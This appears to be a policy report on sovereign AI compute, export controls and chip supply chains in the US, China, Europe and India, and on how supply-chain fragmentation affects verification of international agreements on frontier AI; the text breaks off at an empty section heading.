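# Sovereign AI compute and international coordination on frontier AI

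## Compute stacks, sovereignty and what states want to coordinate

Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state can keep using even if a foreign government or company objects. Governments seek it for AI to protect sensitive data, build their own industries and avoid depending on a supplier who might refuse them. Many of these governments also want some coordination on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a model that humans lose control of or that helps a criminal group in one country can cause harm in others.

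Sovereign compute and international coordination both depend on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors finding the training by finding the chips. This is easiest while one largely shared supply chain makes nearly all of them. Fragmentation, the division of that chain into separate ones under different governments, could change how well states can check an agreement on frontier AI, how they punish a breach, and whether they want an agreement.

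### The layers of a compute stack

A compute stack consists of the layers that a country needs to build and run AI. The bottom layer is chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, while other machines deposit and etch thin layers of material, and test and package the finished chips. Factories use this equipment to make AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors for training and running AI models. These processors are packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Very few firms make AI chips or HBM at scale. Data centres house the chips, cool them and link them through fast networks, and power plants supply the electricity. The layers above the hardware are the models themselves and the software that drives the chips.

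Other lists differ a little. An analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, starts with the industry's "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, then adds talent, capital and research. The physical layers matter most for agreements on frontier AI because chips must be made, shipped and powered, whereas anyone who has a model's code and parameters can copy them at almost no cost.

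Developers need thousands of chips because training a model takes so many calculations. They measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Most of the models that the American developer Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to a disclosure noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. One such chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in a hundred days, a developer needs about 29,000 of these chips, or about 6,000 that are five times as fast. The chips constantly exchange results as they train the model, so developers usually put them close together, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

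A cut-off also takes effect at a different speed in each layer. A cloud company can lock out a customer the same day. A ban on chip sales leaves installed chips running and constrains the customer when it wants to add more or replace them. A ban on chipmaking equipment takes longer still, because it holds back factories that would have made later generations of chips.

### Strong and weak sovereignty

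Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls sovereignty strong when every part of the stack comes from domestic sources, and weak when trusted allies hold some of it. Most countries have so far accepted the weak form. Frazier doubts that this will last, because any dependency looks more like a strategic vulnerability as AI becomes more central to national power. The analyst at CSET instead expects "partial sovereignty", in which a state takes control of some layers and keeps buying others. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, likewise treat sovereignty as a continuum, which better describes what governments build. Frazier's distinction is still useful, because an agreement among rivals depends heavily on whether an outsider can stop a given state from training AI models, and only strong sovereignty rules that out completely.

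A government can own a data centre on its own soil without fully controlling the compute inside it. If the chips are foreign and a foreign cloud company runs the site, the government can still send in the police, but the cloud company's home government can give the company orders, and the chip vendor's home government can refuse an export licence for the next shipment. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates these kinds of control by where the compute is located, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips.

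*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public records of 775 data centre projects outside the United States to examine who operates them. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its nationals and companies abroad, so two governments can have a claim on the same data centre. How much control either government has depends on its power to enforce its claim and on whether the company cooperates. Richardson and colleagues concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty when a foreign firm runs the site. Their evidence supports that general point better than it supports a precise estimate of how much computing capacity foreign firms run, because they could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects and had to use investment as a stand-in for capacity.

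Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other vendors now sell "sovereign" packages that keep data and computing in the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange a customer's dependencies. Singh and Sengupta similarly argue that rules requiring local hosting leave foreign chips, cloud services and pre-trained models in the stack.

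### What states might coordinate on

Proposals for cooperation between rivals vary widely in how much each side has at stake, and those with the least at stake involve talking. Governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident and who tells whom about one, and then each can run its own reporting system. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines a standing body for this, with technical officials and company representatives in its subgroups and a joint review after an incident. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) use the phrase "AI safety in parallel" for such exchanges, in which each side learns about new threats and testing methods and then does its own work at home.

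Joint testing requires rivals to share more, because a good test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains knowledge about such weapons. An earlier essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore proposes barring both sides from explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge in fields like biology. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weighed such dangers across four areas of research. They judged common protocols and verification research easier for rivals to share than testing or infrastructure, mainly because protocols record what both sides already know and verification confirms claims that one side has already made.

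None of this strictly needs verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. A government loses little if it receives a worthless incident report. Two teams that run a test together both see the result, though neither can be sure that the other brought its best model.

Limits on training are a form of mutual restraint, in which each rival accepts them only if the others do too. A party that complies while another cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed. Proposals for what to limit fall into several groups.

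The most familiar proposal for coordination is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which an agreement's rules apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one threshold above which an international authority monitors training runs and another above which the parties may not train older models further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that to enforce a threshold, the parties must agree which types of chip to track and then verify all computing capacity large enough to break the rule.

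Other proposals would limit capability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, and Kaplan considers it incomplete on its own.

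*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting how companies use computing power without limiting the total amount. Companies would log every workload in chip-hours and disclose the share that goes to research on new capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that stronger audits would hold the error to about 6 percent.

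Whichever quantity the parties choose, someone has to turn the promise into a claim that outsiders can check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western authors, focus on this step and stress that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) would start domestically, with outside evaluators working inside each company, and leave agreement with authoritarian governments until later, partly because compliance is so hard to verify.

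Falling training costs complicate agreements that work through compute. backslashN reads Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for such agreements, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply in the same thread points out that the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Even so, a compute threshold has to fall as methods improve, and a lower threshold covers more clusters, including smaller ones.

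### Five ways in which fragmentation could matter

A second supply chain under a rival government could make AI chips harder to count. With one supply chain, the records of a few manufacturers give a fair estimate of how many AI chips exist and who bought them. The rival government may keep the second chain's records secret or falsify them. A second chain also makes "AI chip" harder to define. The draft treaty leaves the exact meaning to an annex, which would have to cover designs that one side knows well and the other has hardly seen.

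Checking what the chips do could also become harder, even if everyone knows where they are. Some schemes build the check into the hardware, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that this may require deep knowledge of chips that their makers regard as sensitive. A rival that helps build the mechanism might also plant a hidden flaw that lets it feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanism openly, with large rewards for finding bugs, and note that some designs might work on any type of chip. Dean and Larsen's logs would require agreed conversion rates, because different chips do different amounts of computing in an hour. For a rival's unfamiliar chip, the parties would have to take someone's word for the rate or test the chip themselves.

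Cutting off supply may become a less effective penalty. Export controls, laws that require a licence to send goods, technology or services to foreign users, let the supplying state threaten to withhold them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes that the United States use this kind of threat, throttling trade, to bring China to a mutual deal on pacing. The threat works only while the other state needs what it would lose, and it gives that state a reason to reduce that need.

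A multipolar race is a competition among three or more powers to reach advanced AI first. New compute stacks might add competitors to such a race, or might only help an existing competitor catch up, and the two effects are easy to confuse. A country can own every chip in its data centres and still be years from a frontier model. Frazier fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which states prepare for competition, cooperate less as a result, and so create the competition they feared. The argument is plausible, but Frazier infers it from the policies of several governments and does not test it.

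Allies, finally, may hedge: they may build their own capacity, pool it with neighbours or buy from a second supplier. Singh and Sengupta's planning model shows where the incentive comes from. A government chooses a level of openness O between 0 (self-sufficiency) and 1 (a fully networked country). Openness brings benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of pO. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ its sensitivity to risk, the best choice is

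O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

as long as that falls between 0 and 1. When a supplier starts making threats, p goes up and openness goes down. The curves are assumptions, so the model gives a direction and no magnitude.

Hedging can also undercut verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to carry security mechanisms, possibly including periodic location checks. These checks would help anyone trying to count chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology that came with such checks.

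### The opposing hypothesis

There is a reasonable case that separate compute stacks would make restraint easier. If a government that buys its chips from a rival accepts a cap on training while it is behind, it stays behind, and the rival can still restrict its supply afterwards. Salib assumes that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington needs a threat. But the same premise supports a different conclusion, that a state with its own supply can sign more safely because it can resume training if the other side breaks the deal.

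Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* applies related reasoning to countries that cannot afford a full stack. It proposes that they pool a deliberately small amount of computing capacity, enough to make dependence reversible and to back up the rules they set. Without any fallback, the paper argues, whoever controls the hardware can disregard those rules when they matter most. There is also a loose precedent for cooperation between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union, each with an arsenal the other did not control, worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of verifying AI agreements, because training runs don't produce the seismic signals that help detect nuclear explosions.

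Several centres of power might also keep any one of them from dominating the rest. A 2026 policy paper from Anthropic argues instead that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that their advantage in compute gives them the means to lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to a zero-sum belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. If several states had comparable capacity, the first to build such a system could be less sure of keeping its advantage, and might see less reason to cut corners. But comparable capacity also makes for a close race, which could give states more reason to cut them.

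A state that supplies its own AI compute is freer to resume training, which makes a limit on training safer to accept but also easier to break. The added safety probably matters more than the temptation to cheat if other states would notice a breach within weeks, but less if they would notice only when a new model appeared. Self-sufficient states would therefore have to rely more on verification than states that share a supplier.

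## How far the American, Chinese, European and Indian stacks are separate

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. China has companies in every layer of the stack but cannot make enough good chips. Europe and India own some data centres and train some models, mostly on American hardware.

Companies often produce abroad, which makes it easy to overstate how much of a stack their home country controls. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) therefore records separately what a country's companies supply and what anyone produces on its territory. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but producers in Switzerland supply only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while plants in Vietnam handle four. American and Chinese companies are present in most or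 all of the supply chain's 14 layers, and companies from most European countries are present in fewer. However, the count ignores volume, so a country gets the same credit for an element whether its companies make a thousand units or ten million.

The main suppliers in each layer are:

| Layer | United States | China | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba | Start-ups; large sites buy American chips | Buys American chips |
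| Fabrication | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan | SMIC | No factory for leading AI chips | First commercial factory under construction, for older types of chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, at an early stage | Imports | Imports |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, state telecoms companies | Mostly American cloud companies, plus public supercomputers | Indian and American companies |
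| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba | Mistral | Sarvam |

### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The American lead is growing, with 78 percent of new capacity going to the United States in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records are less reliable for chips made in China for Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer.

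China's share looks larger when measured by data-centre capacity than by AI chips or computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and puts their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, about 15 in the rest of Asia-Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. That gives China about 22 percent of the total. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, as 何 reports, but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because so many of its chips are slow. The capacity and chip figures aren't directly comparable, since many data centres do no AI work, but they suggest that China is short of fast chips more than of buildings or electricity.

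China has three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). One of China's biggest is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Its computing capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

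Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts compute by owner instead of location. It attributes 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### The United States: strong at the top, dependent lower down

The United States needed foreign factories to build this lead. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. It has started production in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. TSMC's most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

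The American stack also depends on other countries further down the supply chain, often through American or allied companies that manufacture elsewhere. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, 95 percent of it with American, European and Japanese companies. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports an industry finding that only 68 percent of these inputs are made in those places. More than 5 percent come from China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). A factory can't make chips with only 95 percent of its materials, so its exposure depends on how quickly it could find another supplier for the rest.

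Most of the critical suppliers are in allied or friendly places, and the United States has leverage over them. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims the right to require licenses for certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore needs American permission to sell some chips made entirely outside the United States. The Dutch government could stop an ASML shipment to Arizona, but ASML needs American parts to build its machines. A war over Taiwan would endanger the American stack far more than a refusal to export by any of these suppliers' governments.

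Even then, American developers would keep the chips they already have. How long those chips would be enough depends on how fast everyone else's supply grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions grow steadily at that rate, the total stock does too, and 60 percent of it (1 − 1/2.5) is less than a year old. A country that received no chips for a year would have only 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. It could still train a frontier model at the end of that year, but its lead would be much smaller.

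### China: how controls and substitution reinforce each other

China relies on many of the same foreign companies, and the United States has spent seven years cutting it off from them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) is a useful account of how each country's actions provoked the other's.

The American and Chinese stacks began to separate in 2019, when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, including chips, because it feared that the company's equipment would form the backbone of the world's 5G networks. Huawei turned to domestic suppliers, and in 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. By then the Biden administration had gone much further by restricting exports to every company in China. From October 2022, the restrictions covered high-end AI chips, the machines that make them and the components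 of those machines.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules. It sold hundreds of thousands in China, for $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released models close to the frontier that ran well on the H20, and large Chinese companies rushed to buy more. In April the United States blocked sales of the chip to China. In July it reversed the decision, but by then the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy it.

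The reversals made it riskier for Chinese companies to plan around Nvidia's chips. A developer that writes its software for those chips loses much of that work if the supply stops. Huawei's chips may be worse, but American officials cannot take them away. Each restriction therefore sent Huawei customers that it might not have won on quality. Their orders help pay for its next chip, and the engineers who adapt models to Huawei's hardware make it easier for others to switch. DeepSeek, for example, optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. A stronger Huawei gives American officials a reason to tighten the controls on equipment and close the remaining gaps.

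China might have pursued domestic substitutes even without American export controls. According to Brookings, Chinese regulators kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while a local network, UnionPay, caught up. No American export control prompted that. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, so they have a commercial reason to want Nvidia as a second supplier. The controls gave Beijing a better argument for overruling the three companies and probably sped up an existing policy.

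China has gone much further in shifting demand to domestic chips than in producing them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it must print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, since export controls limit its most important ways to expand. Brookings is more hopeful about a design that stacks chip layers, which Huawei says will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. That is Huawei's own claim about a product five years away, and it gives little indication of how many the company could make.

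Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas clusters use optical links to join up to 15,488 chips, with a headline speed of 120 exaflops (1.2 × 10^20 operations a second), according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But larger clusters need more chips, and Huawei is short of them. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, so for now a country that wants to leave Nvidia can't simply switch to Huawei.

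Memory is another bottleneck. HBM is hard to make because a flaw in one layer can spoil the whole stack. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, so Huawei has had to rely on foreign stock and on Chinese production that is only starting. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary working memory, is trying to produce HBM at scale. A worldwide shortage further tightens foreign supplies. The market researcher IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity.

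The shortage has also made CXMT's ordinary memory more attractive to foreign buyers, and higher sales could help the company invest more in HBM. American officials were considering limits on purchases of Chinese memory when Brookings published its analysis in June. Such limits would reduce CXMT's income, leave American buyers with fewer suppliers during a shortage, and further separate the two countries' supply chains.

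### The H200 licences and Chinese rationing

In January 2026 the United States reopened part of its chip trade with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equally or less advanced chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) required that the chips already be on sale in the United States, among other conditions. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell. Brookings describes the aim as keeping Chinese companies dependent on good American chips, so that they wouldn't develop their own, while denying them the best ones.

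The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing did not cooperate, and by mid-May none had received any. Licences spread to more buyers over the summer, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported shipments of about 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent. China was by then granting import licences case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

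Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then grew to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them and its forecast included no further sales. At its 2024 peak, the H20 brought in perhaps $3 billion to $4 billion a quarter. Brookings was therefore premature in June when it said American companies had "exactly zero" of the Chinese market, but it was right to doubt that the old trade would return.

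There may also be a large stock of chips just outside the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to approve their import. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip if it covered all of them. In October, a university paid 437,350 yuan, roughly $60,000, for each of two H200 cards, according to *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026). Retail prices in a shortage run well above Nvidia's own, but not fifteen times above. Either the estimate of the stock is far too high or most of the stock does not appear in the licensed sales.

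American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the stock of foreign chips there is real, its owners are waiting for permission from their own government. China appears to be rationing foreign chips, admitting enough to ease a shortage but not so many that buyers abandon Huawei. This suggests that its domestic chips are good enough for it to refuse some foreign ones, but not adequate to replace them all.

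### The restrictions of November 2026

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. BIS confirmed in June that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A non-Chinese operator could still buy the chips and rent out time on them.

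A rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026, and that took effect three days later, targets the rental of compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on a covered chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule still applies after a chip's first sale, so a data centre that starts with Japanese customers can come under it when it later takes on a large Chinese one.

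The law measures significance in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H200s, in one data centre or in several that work together over a network. The earlier training example needed about 29,000 chips of roughly this class, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training. A Chinese developer could still run smaller models on the capacity that remains, or rent chips in several unconnected data centres, but would find it hard to combine those data centres for one large training run.

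The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Commerce Department thinks they are likely to be diverted. Purchases by companies headquartered in the US can be exempt if the exporter reports them. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that exporters must check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns the customer.

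How much this hurts China depends on how much foreign compute it was using. In June Brookings judged remote access and smuggling too small to demonstrate real dependence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is over five times the AI capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt. The paper's full data are private, but *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the gap could be innocent, because countries record goods that travel through a third country differently. Even so, Brookings' case that China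 can manage without foreign chips looks weaker than it did in June.

It also means that official counts probably understate China's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, leaves out smuggled chips. The rule may already be changing behaviour. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out a gap within the United States, where a Chinese company may legally build a data centre and use it from abroad.

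If enforcement holds, Huawei will gain customers again. But it can't yet meet demand from its existing customers, so Chinese developers will probably have less compute for the next year or two. In the longer term, the extra demand should help Huawei to the extent that SMIC and CXMT can raise their output.

### Europe: large plans for American hardware

The European company ASML makes the machines needed to produce frontier chips, but no European factory produces leading AI chips. European start-ups design AI processors, but none competes with Nvidia in large training clusters. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known model developer, trains largely on Nvidia's chips.

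Under its main programme, the European Union has selected 19 AI factories, which add AI hardware and support for researchers and start-ups to public supercomputing centres. The programme also includes plans for much larger gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the European Commission has proposed €20 billion to help build up to five.

One gigafactory with chips like those in the earlier example could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which is enough for serious training. But Europe depends on American-designed chips. JUPITER, the EU's most powerful supercomputer, is in Germany and runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors, and a gigafactory that opened soon would almost certainly use American designs too. European officials would control access to the gigafactory, but American officials could still decide whether it received replacement chips.

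Two further EU initiatives cover data centres and chip production. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025, aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies had about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market, far behind American companies. A second Chips Act is meant to improve on the first, from 2023, which set a target of 20 percent of world chip production by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7 percent. The target covered every kind of chip, including those for cars, so meeting it would not have given Europe an AI chip.

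Building more data centres may not raise Europe's share of compute much, because others are building faster. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 21 gigawatts for Europe in 2031, or roughly 5 percent of the world total. It expects about 15 percent for China and 11 percent for the rest of the world outside the United States. The forecast looks five years ahead and rests partly on announced projects, some of which will fail. To supply its own frontier training, Europe would need a chip designer and a chip factory as well as more data centres, and it is not close to having either the designer or the factory.

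ASML gives Europe some influence because the Dutch government can refuse to license exports of the company's chipmaking machines. It has refused licences for exports to China, largely under American pressure. But the machines can't help a European developer if the US government has refused its chip order.

### India: domestic rules and foreign chips

India began with less hardware and has concentrated on making what it has widely available. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, and by early 2026 the programme had secured more than 38,000 AI chips, most of them American. It rents time on them to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices. The chips are spread among several cloud providers, so together they are more like a national computing service than a frontier training cluster.

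Sarvam, an Indian start-up, used the programme's compute to train models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it presented at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The models serve Indian languages that larger foreign models often handle badly. India doesn't need a frontier model for this purpose, which may be why its government has spent far less than building one would require.

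India's chip factories will take longer to matter. Tata Electronics and Taiwan's PSMC are building the country's first commercial chip factory in Gujarat. It will start with 28-nanometre and older chips, which are suitable for cars and appliances. Leading manufacturers began making 28-nanometre chips around 2011. The American company Micron also packages and tests memory in Gujarat. Both plants give India experience and a place in the supply chain, but neither would help replace an Nvidia chip.

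The newest large project draws on three countries. At the same summit, G42, a technology group owned by the United Arab Emirates, agreed to install an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the Emirates supply the money, American companies supply the chips, and India sets the rules and keeps the data on its territory. At 40 percent of its stated speed, the machine would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. That is fast enough to be useful for research and smaller models, but too slow for a developer trying to stay at the frontier.

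Joshi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they can still choose which layers to build, combine suppliers from several countries and insist on their own law at home. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence". It suits India well, because India gets more compute than it could afford alone and Indian courts decide what happens to the data. But the approach manages commercial dependence better than political dependence. The chips are American even when Emirati money pays for them, so if Washington refused to allow their export, all three partners would be affected at once. Nvidia alone supplied the processors for 52 percent of the infrastructure projects in a worldwide survey that Joshi cites, and a second supplier is often another American company.

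### Models still cross the divide

The governments have separated models much less than chips. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cross borders in both directions, and the strongest come from Chinese developers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting these Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

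Dependence on a downloaded model is weaker than dependence on a chip supplier. No one in Beijing can switch off a copy running on an American company's server. If the developer stops publishing, the company loses only the next version and can move to another model, although the House chairs warn that removing Chinese models later could take years. Downloading a strong model does not give a country the ability to train its successor.

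China may soon have more control over its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Other open-source exports would still need a licence, but the process would be simplified. If the draft becomes law, Beijing could delay a new release without restricting existing downloads, so foreign companies would be less certain about future models than they are now.

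The United States has meanwhile loosened its legal controls on model exports. Morrison Foerster notes that the November chip rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a licence category for exports of model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. American developers still keep the weights of their best models secret for commercial reasons. China is therefore preparing broader legal controls than the United States has, even though Chinese companies publish more of their models' weights.

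### Which stacks could train without foreign consent

None of the four stacks is independent in the strict sense of Frazier's strong sovereignty. They differ on the looser test of whether a foreign government could stop a country from training frontier models for several years.

The United States comes closest to having a separate stack. It already has enough chips for many frontier training runs, and the foreign companies that make its next chips have strong reasons to keep selling to it. China could disrupt its supply of materials but could not quickly stop its training runs. Its independence depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait, because neither the factories in Arizona nor those in South Korea could soon replace Taiwan's.

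How separate China's stack is depends on how much compute frontier training takes. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example. Huawei's headline speed for its 15,488-chip cluster is probably for less precise arithmetic than training needs. If training ran at a quarter of that speed and lost another 60 percent to delays, one cluster would still perform 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. A Chinese developer could then attempt such runs without Nvidia if Huawei delivered just a handful of clusters.

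Keeping up with the frontier is harder than completing one training run, because developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers, and American companies have far more compute for both. Chinese models are already months behind, even with smuggled and rented chips. If the November rule cuts off many of those chips, the gap may grow before Huawei's production catches up. China can probably sustain training near the frontier on domestic chips, but its developers have not yet had to do so.

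Europe and India could not support frontier training over a rival's objections because their access to new AI chips depends on the United States. Europe could pay for enough chips and use its position in lithography to bargain for access, but it has no substitute if bargaining fails. India is further behind in both money and hardware. Only the American and Chinese stacks could support such training, and China's is much smaller and its independence less certain.

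## Counting chips when there is more than one supply chain

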